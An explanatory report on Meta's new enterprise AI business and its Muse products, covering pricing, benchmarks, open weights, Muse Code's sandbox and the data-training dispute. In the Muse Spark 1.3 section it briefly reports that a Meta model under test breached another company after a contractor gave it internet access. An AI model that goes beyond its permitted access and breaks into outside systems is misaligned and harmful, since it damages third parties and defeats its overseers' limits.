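# Meta Enterprise Platform: Meta's business AI offering and the hiring of CJ Desai to lead it

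## What Meta announced and the terms needed to follow it

Meta Enterprise Platform is the business through which Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sells artificial intelligence (AI) products to other companies and software developers. Meta announced the business on 28 September 2026 and said the same day that Chirantan "CJ" Desai, until then chief executive of the database company MongoDB, would lead it. Desai becomes chief enterprise platform officer and reports directly to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive.

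Zuckerberg called the new business "the next major pillar" of Meta's business in a post on X, quoted in *"Next major pillar": Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform* (Dina, 2026). He said it would begin by offering businesses and developers Meta's full technology stack, from the underlying models to finished applications. He named four products: the Muse agent, Meta Business Agent, Muse API and Muse Code.

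Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising, so a second "pillar" would mean companies paying it for software as well as for access to an audience. On its newsroom page, Meta (2026) described the purpose more modestly, as helping businesses use AI to grow. Desai was more specific. According to 龙's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *挖来MongoDB CEO震惊华尔街，Meta高调进军企业AI业务*, he said the unit would concentrate on turning Meta's AI technology into products and services that companies can deploy.

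### The strengths Zuckerberg claimed

Zuckerberg also listed four strengths that he thinks equip Meta to do this and set it apart from most companies: the quality of its models, its agents, the scale of its computing infrastructure, and its long experience of working with businesses. *Meta launches enterprise AI platform to drive business opportunities* (Hutchinson, 2026) reproduces his statement. He tied these strengths to superintelligence, the industry's word for AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work, which he expects to open new opportunities for businesses. These are a chief executive's claims about his own company, and the public evidence for them is uneven.

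In *Introducing Muse*, its press release for the Muse agent, Meta described Muse Spark, its current family of language models, as its most capable to date. That compares Muse Spark with Meta's earlier models, not with other companies' models. The Muse agent had been out for twenty days when Zuckerberg made the claim. 龙 reported that it had quickly become the most downloaded app in the US Apple and Android stores, which is good evidence of consumer interest but weak evidence that companies will pay for it.

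Infrastructure is the easiest of the four to accept. Meta reportedly plans up to $145 billion in capital expenditure for 2026 (spending on long-lived assets, for Meta mainly data centers and the computers in them). It is less clear whether outside customers will be able to use those data centers directly. According to earlier reports, Meta was considering selling spare computing capacity, as SpaceX already does, but Zuckerberg did not say on 28 September whether Meta had any immediate plan to do so.

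The claim that Meta has long worked with businesses is the best supported. Desai wrote on LinkedIn that Meta already serves millions of advertisers and hundreds of millions of businesses. Martin Peers of the technology publication The Information, whom 龙 quoted, argued that it is easier to sell a new product to an existing customer. But buying advertisements on Instagram does not require a shop to trust Meta with its internal documents or source code. Meta has tried selling office software before, but its collaboration tool, Workplace, lost out to its rival Slack, and Meta shut it down.

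### What Meta did not specify

Meta did not say what the platform costs, when and in which countries companies can buy it, or what the contract terms are. The contract terms matter more here than for most software because the platform can send email and place orders, and a buyer will want to know who bears the loss if it gets one wrong. Buyers will also want to know whether Meta may use the buyer's data to train future models, and how much downtime the contract allows.

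There is no sign so far that Meta has filled these gaps for the platform as a whole. Later coverage has more on the intended customers than on the terms, but its descriptions of those customers differ. Telecompaper's *Meta to launch Enterprise Platform incorporating Muse AI and B2B messaging agent* presented the platform as a new tier of enterprise software, which usually suggests large organisations. MediaPost's *Meta Launches More Business-Facing Muse AI Offerings* (2026), published on 1 October, described an effort to bring Meta's technology to small and medium-sized businesses. The two groups buy software very differently, since a small business such as a bakery wants to sign up in a few minutes, while a bank's lawyers may spend months on the contract.

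What a buyer can find are separate terms for the separate products, set before the platform existed:

- **Meta Business Agent** was free to start when Meta expanded it in June, with paid subscriptions to follow "in the coming months".
- **The Muse agent** is free for most of what people need, in Meta's phrase, with subscriptions for heavier use. Meta launched it for individuals aged 18 and over in the United States.
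- **Muse API and Muse Code** have prices of their own, which depend on the model or plan.

A firm with 5,000 employees cannot tell from these details what it would pay to give each employee a Muse agent, or whether Meta would offer this.

### Models, agents, APIs, tokens and open weights

A *language model* is a program that takes in text and produces text, one piece at a time, by calculating which piece is likely to come next. The calculation depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts its training text well. By itself, a model only returns output and cannot open a web page or send an email.

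An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to reach a goal someone has set. Usually, the program gives the model the goal and a list of available tools, such as a web browser or a calendar, and the model produces a request to use one. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. This loop repeats until the task is done or the agent needs a person's permission to continue.

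A chatbot can help someone draft an email, while an agent can, at least in theory, receive a colleague's message, work out a suitable answer and send it (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) compared the Muse agent to a computer on Meta's servers that can connect to and control a person's email, calendar or health information on command. The comparison is nearly literal, since each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in Meta's cloud.

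An *API*, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. With a model API, the model runs on the provider's servers, and the customer's program sends it text over the internet and receives text in return. A company can use this to build the model into its own website or internal tools.

Providers measure and bill that use in *tokens*. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, and a thousand English words come to very roughly 1,300 tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, processing a thousand contracts of a thousand words each would cost about $1.30. In practice, providers usually charge a higher rate for the text the model produces than for the text a customer sends.

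Agents use many more tokens than single questions because, at each step, the program typically sends the model the whole record of the task so far, including the goal, the earlier actions and their results. In a fifty-step task, the customer may pay for the opening instructions fifty times, although many providers discount repeated text.

A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that others can run it on their own machines. Meta did this for years with Llama, its earlier family of models. In 2024 The Decoder, which used the looser label "open-source", reported more than 600 million downloads. A company that runs Llama on its own computers pays for the hardware and electricity but pays Meta nothing per token. When a company uses a model through an API, the model runs on the seller's machines, and the seller can charge for every request.

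These terms make the four products easier to tell apart. The examples use imaginary companies but describe functions that Meta offers.

- **Muse API** gives a company's own programs access to Meta's models. A hotel chain could send each guest review to a model and store the two-line summary that comes back.
- **Muse Code** is a coding agent that runs in a terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. An engineer at an insurer could describe a fault in the program that calculates premiums, and Muse Code would plan a repair, edit the files and check the result.
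- **The Muse agent** is a personal assistant that acts for its user. The owner of a small design studio could ask it to book flights to a trade fair. It would open a browser, fill out the forms and come back for approval before paying.
- **Meta Business Agent** answers a company's customers in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. A hair salon could have it reply to a question about prices at eleven at night, book the appointment, and pass a complaint to a member of staff.

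Some of these names are easy to confuse. "Muse" on its own usually means the personal agent, but the word also appears in the names of the coding agent, the API and the underlying models. The Meta Business Agent Platform, which Meta introduced in June 2026, is a set of tools that larger companies use to build and customise their business agents and connect them to outside systems such as the online-shop software Shopify. It is much narrower than Meta Enterprise Platform, the business that Meta announced in September.

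### How the products came before the platform

All four products were on the market before Meta announced the business that now sells them. Muse Code and the Muse agent run on Muse Spark, a model family that is older than the four products.

| Date in 2026 | What Meta launched | Place in Meta Enterprise Platform |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark, a family of language models | Supplies the models for other products |
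| 3 June | Meta Business Agent, for businesses worldwide | One of the four named products |
| 9 July | A paid API, under the name Meta Model API | One of the four, as Muse API |
| 5 August | Muse Code | One of the four |
| 8 September | The Muse agent, in the United States | One of the four |
| 28 September | Meta Enterprise Platform | The business that sells all four |

By 28 September, Meta Business Agent had been available worldwide for just under four months and the Muse agent for less than three weeks. Telecompaper wrote that the platform would "roll up" the existing Business Agent service alongside the other three products. The announcement changed who at Meta is responsible for these products and how the company presents them to buyers. It did not add a fifth product, but Zuckerberg said the business would offer these four first, so more may follow.

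Muse API is the only entry whose match is partly inferred. Meta opened its paid service in July under a different name, and the September announcement uses the name "Muse API." Meta most likely renamed the service or made it part of a broader brand, since reports of the announcement don't describe a second API.

Meta Business Agent had earlier versions before June. In *Be There for Every Customer With Meta Business Agent*, Meta (2026) said that more than one million businesses were already using such an agent on WhatsApp and Messenger. Reuters' *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (2026) specified that these were earlier chatbot versions. In June, Meta added the ability to act. Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, told Reuters that the company wanted the agent to complete payments, process bookings and place orders, whereas the older bots had followed fixed rules. The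 one million figure is therefore evidence of demand for automated replies, but it does not show how many businesses had let an agent take orders or payments.

In 2024, Meta set up an earlier unit to sell AI to companies, called Business AI, under Clara Shih, formerly head of AI at the software company Salesforce. The Decoder reported at the time that the group's task was to make Meta's AI available to companies of all sizes, which is close to Desai's new job. Shih left after a year, according to 龙.

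In a reorganisation in the first half of 2026, Meta created a team called Enterprise Solutions, led by Gleit. The team planned to send engineers to work inside customers' organisations, where they would write custom code and help the models produce useful results, as Anthropic and other AI companies do. When Reuters interviewed Gleit in June, she was already working to consolidate Meta's various agents because, she said, small businesses kept telling her they wanted "one place that can do all the things".

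Meta Enterprise Platform extends that consolidation to the developer tools and the personal agent, and puts them under an executive hired from outside Meta who reports to Zuckerberg. How Gleit's team fits into the new structure is still unclear.

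## Muse API: how companies buy Meta's models

Muse API is almost certainly the same paid service Meta opened in July as Meta Model API. Two weeks after the September announcement, Meta offered a new model through "Meta Model API" in *Muse Wonder* (2026), and it used that name again on 9 November in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026). Meta is unlikely to have kept using the old name for six weeks if it had renamed the service. "Muse API" looks like a label for the platform's product list, so developers who want to sign up will probably find the service under Meta Model API.

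### One request, step by step

A developer first creates an account and an API key, a secret string that Meta uses to identify whom to bill. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) explains that the developer then needs to set only Meta's server address, the key and the name of a model. The service accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a company whose software already works with either of them can switch to Meta, or away from it, by changing a few lines of code.

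Suppose a shop uses the API to answer customers, and one of them sends a photo of a broken kettle and asks for a refund. The shop's program sends Meta a request with several parts:

- standing instructions, such as the refund policy and the tone to use
- the customer's message and the photo
- a list of tools the model may ask for, each with a name, a description and the details it needs, for example a tool that looks up an order by its number

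The request could also include audio, video or PDF files, according to *Models*, a page of Meta's developer documentation. The model returns only text. Its context window, the most text it can handle at once, is 1,048,576 tokens. That is about 1,573 A4 pages, according to the *Muse Spark 1.2* page by Artificial Analysis, a testing company.

Muse Spark is a *reasoning model*, which means it generates intermediate steps before it answers. In this case it would probably return a request to look up the order. The shop's program would then run the search and send back the result for the model to use in its reply. The model has no direct access to the shop's database, so the shop decides which requests to carry out. Meta runs web search on its own servers, however, and returns an answer with citations.

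Longer jobs repeat this exchange many times. In one Meta demonstration, Muse Spark fixed five bugs that the developers had planted in a sample project, taking 7.6 turns on average.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists standard prices of $1.25 per million input tokens, $4.25 per million output tokens and $0.15 per million cached input tokens. Cached input is text that Meta's servers have processed recently, such as a refund policy repeated at the top of every request. The reasoning that the model generates before its answer counts as output, and developers can limit it by choosing a lower reasoning effort.

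At these prices, Meta does not train its models on a customer's requests or the replies, though it offers a steep discount to customers who allow it. *Day 0 support*, a guide from LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to many different models, lists a limit of 3,000 requests a minute for each team paying standard prices, which is far more than a small support desk would send.

### From Muse Spark 1.1 to 1.3

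Meta released three paid versions of Muse Spark in eight weeks. The service opened on 9 July with version 1.1, at first only to developers in the United States. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, this version was better than April's original at using tools, operating a computer and writing code.

Version 1.2 followed on 5 August and was mainly an update for programmers. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta as saying that it had greatly increased the computing power used for training on coding tasks and had trained the model together with Muse Code. Van Weelie (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*, reports gains on Meta's own tests. The score rose from 76.2% to 82.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of tasks in a command-line terminal, and from 53.0% to 59.3% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long programming jobs. But in a later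 table, Meta lists version 1.2 at only 55.0% on DeepSWE, which would reduce that gain to two points.

Version 1.3 came out on 2 September at the same price. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) describes a model that follows detailed instructions over longer tasks, asks questions when a request is ambiguous, and asks for confirmation before taking actions with serious consequences. Meta told developers that in internal tests the model used about 20% fewer tool calls and 25% fewer tokens than version 1.2. If that holds for a customer's work, the same job should cost roughly a quarter less.

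These are some of the results Meta published for version 1.3, next to those of two rival models current at the time. "Max" is a higher reasoning setting than "xhigh".

| Test and what it measures | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | GPT 5.6 Sol (max) | Claude Opus 5 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: tasks in a terminal | 88.8 | 82.9 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| DeepSWE v1.1: long programming jobs | 75.4 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
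| OSWorld 2.0: using desktop software, whole tasks only | 32.0 | 17.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| AutomationBench: business workflows from start to finish | 49.6 | 38.2 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens: finding details in very long texts | 98.1 | 55.5 | 73.8 | not given |
| GDPval-AA v2: professional knowledge work, rating | 1754 | 1615 | 1710 | 1824 |

By Meta's figures, version 1.3 roughly matched GPT 5.6 Sol and Opus 5 in coding. It did much better than GPT 5.6 Sol with very long texts but was clearly behind Opus 5 in professional knowledge work. The improvement over version 1.2 is harder to judge because Meta ran the new model at a higher reasoning setting. Some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning, which customers pay for.

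Most customers could not use that setting on launch day. Meta released 1.3 with its existing reasoning modes and said that max would follow "after we finish additional safety testing". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that Meta had stronger models in development and that safety was one of the most important topics inside the company (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). He added that, unlike other leading laboratories, Meta had not needed to pause any work over safety. The article also mentioned that a Meta model under test had breached another company after a contractor gave it internet access.

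Despite the delay, some of Meta's partners already had max in a limited preview, according to a post by Artificial Analysis that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026).

### What Artificial Analysis measured

That post gave the preview version a score of 62 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several test results into one number. Only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored higher. The largest part of the gain over version 1.2 came from Tau3-Bench Banking, a test in which a model handles a bank's customer service. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded 52% for version 1.3 at max, up from 35% for version 1.2 and the best result of any model at the time.

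Five days later Artificial Analysis removed the banking test from the index. Its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* shows that it replaced the test with one of business workflows and moved to a harder version of Terminal-Bench. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* now gives the same model and setting a score of 37, below the median of 44 for comparable models. The index now consists of different and harder tests, so the fall from 62 to 37 does not mean that the model got worse. The new position still matters to buyers because it compares version 1.3 with the models on sale today.

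Artificial Analysis also calls the model "very verbose" because it generated 123 million tokens during the tests. Customers pay for each token the model generates, so their bills can be high even if the price per token is low.

### Which model leads the API now

Muse Spark is no longer Meta's best model. Muse Wonder, which Meta released on 12 October, is the most capable model that customers can use through the API. A stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, is available only to Muse Code subscribers (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*). Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to the price-tracking site ModelIndex.ai (*Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

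Meta then launched Muse Ember, a small model for routine work such as sorting requests and extracting data from documents, on 9 November. It cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Wonder scored 44 on the index and cost $6.95 per test task, while Ember scored 36 and cost $0.14.

Ember's main weakness is factual knowledge. In a test of recall, it answered 21.1% of questions correctly, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. This weakness matters less to a shop that supplies its own policies and order records in each request than to a company that wants a research assistant. Ember's prices all triple when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens, according to TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026).

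Meta released Ember 1.1 on 8 December. Meta's *Muse Ember 1.1* (2026) reports a score of 41 on the Artificial Analysis index at $0.077 per task. The score is above Muse Spark 1.3's and three points below Wonder's November score, although small revisions to the index make such narrow gaps uncertain. Levytam (2026) reported in *Meta Releases Muse Ember 1.1 With Better Coding and Lower API Prices* that the model is free through 15 December and will then cost 30% less than its predecessor.

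Wonder is the strongest model on the API, and Ember 1.1 is the newest and by far the cheapest to run. Spark 1.3 is now hard to recommend for new projects unless a company's own trials show that it does better on the company's tasks. Such trials are worthwhile because published scores can differ even for the same model. Meta's table lists the first Ember at 37.8 on AutomationBench-AA, whereas Artificial Analysis reported 68.1%, probably because partly completed tasks were counted differently.

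### What a support desk would pay

Consider a company that handles 100,000 support conversations a month. Each one uses 6,000 input tokens, for the instructions and the customer's messages, and 500 output tokens. That makes 600 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens. At Muse Spark's standard prices, the monthly bill is:

600 × $1.25 + 50 × $4.25 = $750.00 + $212.50 = $962.50

To compare models with a single number, buyers often use a *blended price*, the average price per million tokens for a given mix of input and output. With *r* input tokens for every output token, the formula is:

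blended price = (*r* × input price + output price) ÷ (*r* + 1)

A common assumption is three input tokens for every output token, which gives Muse Spark an average price of (3 × $1.25 + $4.25) ÷ 4 = $2.00 per million tokens. The support desk uses twelve input tokens for every output token, so its average is about $1.48.

The table applies both calculations to other models at their list prices, without any discount for cached text.

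| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Blended price, 3 to 1 | Monthly bill for the support desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | $4.00 | $20.00 | $8.00 | $3,400.00 |
| Median for models comparable to Muse Spark 1.2 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $4.00 | $1,700.00 |
| **Muse Spark 1.3** | $1.25 | $4.25 | $2.00 | $962.50 |
| Muse Ember 1.0 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $85.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $85.00 |
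| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $85.00 |
| Muse Ember 1.1, after 15 December | $0.07 | $0.35 | $0.14 | $59.50 |

The prices for Ember 1.1 follow from the 30% cut. The median comes from Artificial Analysis and dates from when Muse Spark 1.3 was Meta's newest model, so it may have changed since. Only a rough comparison is available for the largest rival models. SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, describes Wonder's price as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

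Meta entered this market as the cheap option. In July, *Meta thinks its newer, cheaper AI is the best way* (Bonggolto, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Meta would charge about a quarter of what the top providers did. That advantage has narrowed. The support desk would now pay about eleven times as much for Muse Spark 1.3 as for the small models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta needed Ember to match them.

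The Muse Spark bill falls to $522.50 if 4,000 of the 6,000 input tokens are the same instructions every time and Meta's servers have them cached for every request. Without caching, if the model generates 1,500 reasoning tokens before each 500-token answer, the bill rises to $1,600.

Models with equal token prices can also differ in cost because some produce more working than others. Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same input and output prices, and both scored 36 on the index in November at their highest settings. But Haiku cost $0.41 per task and Ember $0.14, most likely because Haiku used more tokens. A company should therefore run a few hundred of its own conversations through each model and compare the total charges.

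### Muse Spark Open: the version companies can run themselves

On 15 October Meta published the weights of one Muse Spark model, Muse Spark Open, so that companies can use it without going through Meta's API. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by a team at Meta, explains that the model builds on the August release. Meta gave it extra safety training because anyone who runs the model on its own lacks the safeguards in Meta's own service.

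The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for any one token. All 816 billion still have to fit in memory, since the next token may need a different set. The calculation each token takes depends mostly on the number of active parameters, so the model is much faster than its full size suggests.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the model on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 816 of their combined 1,024 gigabytes, and each token requires the computers to read roughly 42 gigabytes. One machine reads 1.2 terabytes a second, so it could read that much at most 29 times a second. That speed would suit a single engineer better than a support desk with hundreds of customers.

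A company that runs the model itself, such as a hospital or a bank, can keep its documents on its own machines, train the model further on its own examples, and keep using a version after Meta retires it from the API. But it has to buy or rent the hardware and employ people who can run it. The support desk in the example would struggle to justify that on cost, because its API bill is under $1,000 a month.

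Companies can also use Muse Spark Open without running their own hardware, through APIs from Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq and several other hosts. This gives them less privacy than running the model in-house, but they can switch hosts if the price or the service gets worse. A company should check the licence before choosing either option. Meta says that its "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some cannot.

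Outside reviewers rate the model as good but not outstanding. Lambert (2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*) called it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", though still behind the best Chinese ones. Aleinikov (2026, *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*) reported that it scored 39 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 45 and 44 for the two Chinese models. It cost $0.84 per task to run, compared with about $2 for the other two.

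Muse Spark Open probably takes some business away from Meta's paid service, especially from Muse Spark 1.3. The two models share a base and have similar scores, so companies can now get that level of quality from several competing hosts. Wonder and Ember are less exposed to this competition because Meta has not published their weights. Ember 1.1 also costs about a tenth of Aleinikov's per-task figure for Muse Spark Open, so customers who mainly want low prices still have a reason to pay Meta.

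The open model may even bring Meta some customers, since a team can build and test a product on Muse Spark Open and later send its harder requests to Wonder. But if the team's software works with several hosts, the team can just as easily send those requests to OpenAI or Anthropic, so Meta will have to win that business on quality and price.

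## Muse Code: the coding agent and its two prices

A company that wants a coding agent can build one on Meta's API or install Muse Code, a ready-made agent that Meta launched on 5 August and has since taken out of beta. Muse Code runs on macOS or Linux. It edits files on the engineer's computer, but the model runs on Meta's servers, so Muse Code has to send parts of the company's code there.

### From instruction to tested repair

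Take the insurer's engineer from the earlier example, and say the premium program charges the wrong rate to drivers who turn 25 partway through a policy. The engineer starts Muse Code in the project's folder and describes the fault. Three commands, which van Weelie lists, then structure the work:

- **/plan** turns the request into a written plan, perhaps to correct the age calculation and add a test for mid-policy birthdays. The work waits until the engineer approves the plan.
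- **/grill** stress-tests the plan until it holds up. Here it might reveal that renewal letters use the same faulty calculation.
- **/goal** gives the agent an objective to work toward, such as "all premium tests pass".

To reach the goal, the model edits a file, runs the tests, reads any errors and edits again. This process validates only what the tests cover. If no test covers drivers born on 29 February, the code can pass every test and still mishandle them, so the engineer has to read the changes too.

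Muse Code also limits what the agent can do while it works. *Meta Muse Code review* (Kira, 2026) describes these limits from Meta's documentation. Kira works for eesel, which sells AI agents for customer support. Commands run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. They can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and the first connection to any new network address needs approval. If Muse Code can't confirm that the sandbox is active, it refuses to run the command. An engineer can switch off both the sandbox and the approvals with one option, but Meta warns against using it on any computer with real credentials.

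### Background agents and the event log

The main agent works in the same loop as other agents, but Meta added background agents that stay active for the whole session. According to Meta's launch text, which IT-Online reprinted, this avoids gathering the same information twice. In the insurer's case, a background agent that had already read the billing code would not need to reread it when a later step involved billing.

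For a job with several separate parts, the main agent also creates a child agent for each part. Each child works in its own copy of the project (a git worktree), so the children can't overwrite each other's edits. The engineer can then review and merge their work one piece at a time. In a Meta demonstration with six children, four ran at once and two waited. Kira warns new users that the Escape key interrupts the main agent but leaves the background work running, which only the /stop command ends.

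Muse Code records every model call, tool run, approval and edit in an append-only log on the engineer's computer. After a crash, it rebuilds the session from the log and continues, so a job that has run for hours does not have to start over.

Van Weelie describes the recovery as exact, but Meta's documentation makes a more limited claim. If the computer fails while Muse Code is saving a file, the log records the outcome as unknown, and the agent has instructions to check the file before trying again. Engineers can use the log to see what went wrong, but not to undo a command that deleted a database.

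### Training the model and the tool together

Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 to work inside Muse Code. In the launch post that Willison quotes, Meta mentions "rejection sampled harness trajectories". A harness is the program around a model that supplies its tools and instructions, and a trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task. In rejection sampling, developers let a model attempt many tasks, then train on only the good attempts.

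The model practises with the exact tools it will have later, so it should send fewer failed requests. It can also learn when to hand work to another agent, and what to keep when Muse Code shortens the record of a long session. The customer uses fewer tokens when the model makes fewer mistakes.

Meta also used the older Muse Spark 1.1 to create difficult coding tasks and grade candidate solutions for the new model's training. This method produces practice material cheaply, but errors in the older model's grading can carry over to the new model.

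A model trained this way may become too dependent on one tool. Meta says it trained the model across several harnesses so that it would still work well in others. One user who tried it in OpenCode, another coding tool, reported that it got stuck searching files and could not finish a simple task. That is a single complaint, but the test results give some reason to take it seriously.

### How well it codes

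Meta's launch charts showed large gains for version 1.2 on two public tests. As Kira noticed, Meta ran the new model in Muse Code and the old one in a generic harness, mini-swe-agent, on both tests, so the gains reflect both a better model and a different harness. Meta disclosed the different harnesses in small grey print on the charts.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Gain | Harness |
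|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 76.2 | 82.9 | 6.7 | Changed |
| DeepSWE v1.1, 113 tasks | 53.0 | 59.3 | 6.3 | Changed |
| Meta's internal test, 440 tasks | 68.3 | 70.6 | 2.3 | Not named |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | 71.3 | 72.2 | 0.9 | Same for both |

The last row, reported by Tenten, is the only independent result, and it shows hardly any improvement in coding. The pattern across the tests suggests that Muse Code itself contributed a good part of the improvement. Kira infers from the internal test that the harness accounted for about two thirds of the gain, but that goes too far because the tests contain different tasks and their scores aren't directly comparable. A company that wants to use the model in its existing tools may see less improvement than one that plans to use Muse Code.

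In Meta's coding tests, version 1.3 of the model had its clearest lead in answering questions about an unfamiliar codebase. Meta reported a score of 59.4, compared with 53.5 for GPT 5.6 Sol and 52.7 for Claude Opus 5.

Meta also described runs of up to 24 hours, with more than 1,000 tool calls, in which version 1.2 sped up small programs for Nvidia chips. The runs show that Muse Code can keep a long job going, but van Weelie notes that Meta presents them as a demonstration, not a benchmark.

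There are few tests of Muse Code by independent users. Kira read roughly 220 comments on the launch and found none that compared it side by side on a real project with Claude Code or Codex, the equivalent tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. One person who used it for side projects called it "rough around the edges" but good for the price.

Public evidence of use is also weak. Amplifying's *Muse Code*, a tracker page, counted 568 public code contributions that credited the tool by 12 October. In a sample of 100, 83 came from one project. The count leaves out private company code, where most paid work would happen, so it can't show how many businesses use Muse Code.

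### Two prices for the same model

Meta launched Muse Code with no subscription, and customers paid for tokens at one of two rates. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* confirms that both rates buy the same model with the same weights. But at the cheaper rate, called Contributor, Meta may train future models on what the customer sends and receives.

| | Standard | Contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $1.25 | $0.10 |
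| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.15 | $0.002 |
| Output, per million tokens | $4.25 | $0.20 |
| Requests per minute at launch | 3,000 | 60 |
| Tokens per minute at launch | 4 million | 2.1 million |
| Meta may train on prompts and outputs | No | Yes |

A long coding session might use 6 million input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens:

Standard: 6 × $1.25 + 0.5 × $4.25 = $7.50 + $2.125 ≈ $9.63

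Contributor: 6 × $0.10 + 0.5 × $0.20 = $0.60 + $0.10 = $0.70

In practice both bills should be lower because Meta automatically applies the cached rate to repeated text, according to eesel AI's *Meta Muse Code pricing*. If 5 million of the 6 million input tokens were cached, the session would cost about $4.13 on Standard and $0.21 on Contributor.

iGeeksBlog's *Meta launches Muse Code for Mac with cheaper pricing* reports that Standard allowed fifty times as many requests as Contributor at launch. The difference is smaller in practice because a coding agent can easily send 100,000 tokens of files and history with each request. If cached tokens count toward the token limit, Standard allows 40 such requests a minute and Contributor allows 21. By mid-August Meta had raised Contributor's limit to 100 requests a minute, which LiteLLM notes applies to a whole team. In a team of twenty engineers,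 each would get five requests a minute, and several child agents working for one engineer could use those up quickly.

If each of those twenty engineers ran one uncached session on each of 21 working days, the monthly bill would be about $4,043 on Standard and $294 on Contributor, a saving of around $3,750. A discount of that proportion would matter to a student, but an insurer that already pays twenty engineers has little reason to hand over its pricing code for that saving.

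### Which terms still hold

Meta kept both of Muse Spark's token prices when it released version 1.3, and Amplifying still listed the same Standard price on 12 October. LiteLLM found no end date on the Contributor discount. Muse Wonder, which customers can also use in Muse Code, costs more.

What has changed is how people buy the tool. Meta now also sells four subscription plans, whose prices it shows only during sign-up:

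- **Everyday Usage** allows 10 to 50 prompts every five hours.
- **High Usage** allows five times as much.
- **Power Usage** allows twenty times as much and includes Muse Wonder Full.
- **Maximum Usage** allows eighty times as much and also includes Wonder Full.

These plans fix one early complaint. In August, customers could set an email alert but not a spending limit, and one developer decided against signing up for fear of an accidental $100 bill. Subscribers who reach their plan's limit now wait for it to reset or move to a higher plan.

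The plans also make it easier to send an employer's code to Meta for training by accident. According to Amplifying, subscriptions have Contributor mode on by default, so a subscriber has to find the setting and turn it off, whereas a customer who pays by token has to choose the Contributor model by name. Turning the setting off keeps only future content out of training.

### The dispute over training on customers' code

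Coding sessions are unusually useful for training. Kilo, a company with its own coding agent, explains that each session contains a problem, an attempt to solve it, and evidence of whether the attempt worked, such as whether the tests passed and whether the engineer accepted the change. Ordinary web text doesn't include that evidence.

Companies object to this because their code may hold trade secrets, such as the rules an insurer uses to price risk, and a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data for other users. The code may also belong to someone else. In August Meta extended its terms to require developers to guarantee that they have the necessary rights to the code, libraries and databases they connect, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta may use Content to provide Services*. A software agency that used Contributor on a client's project would probably need the client's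 permission first.

Meta replies that customers have a choice. Its price list marks the Contributor model "Used to improve our products" and the Standard model "Not used to improve our products". Some developers found this refreshing, and one called it "one of the most honest offers ever made by a corporation" in *Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Others in the discussion pointed out that OpenAI already gives some customers free tokens in return for their data.

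Commenters in that thread argued more angrily about whether Meta would keep its promise to customers who pay full price. Several expected it to train on those customers' code anyway. One cited reports that Meta had intercepted its users' encrypted traffic to other companies' apps, and another offered to give $1,000 to charity if no such scandal emerged within 18 months.

Willison took Meta's side. He argued that if Meta lied to paying customers and breached its contract with them, it would be exposed to lawsuits in a way that it wasn't over its treatment of Facebook's free users. A critic answered that customers can't sue over a breach they can't detect. Willison replied that sensible companies don't take that risk.

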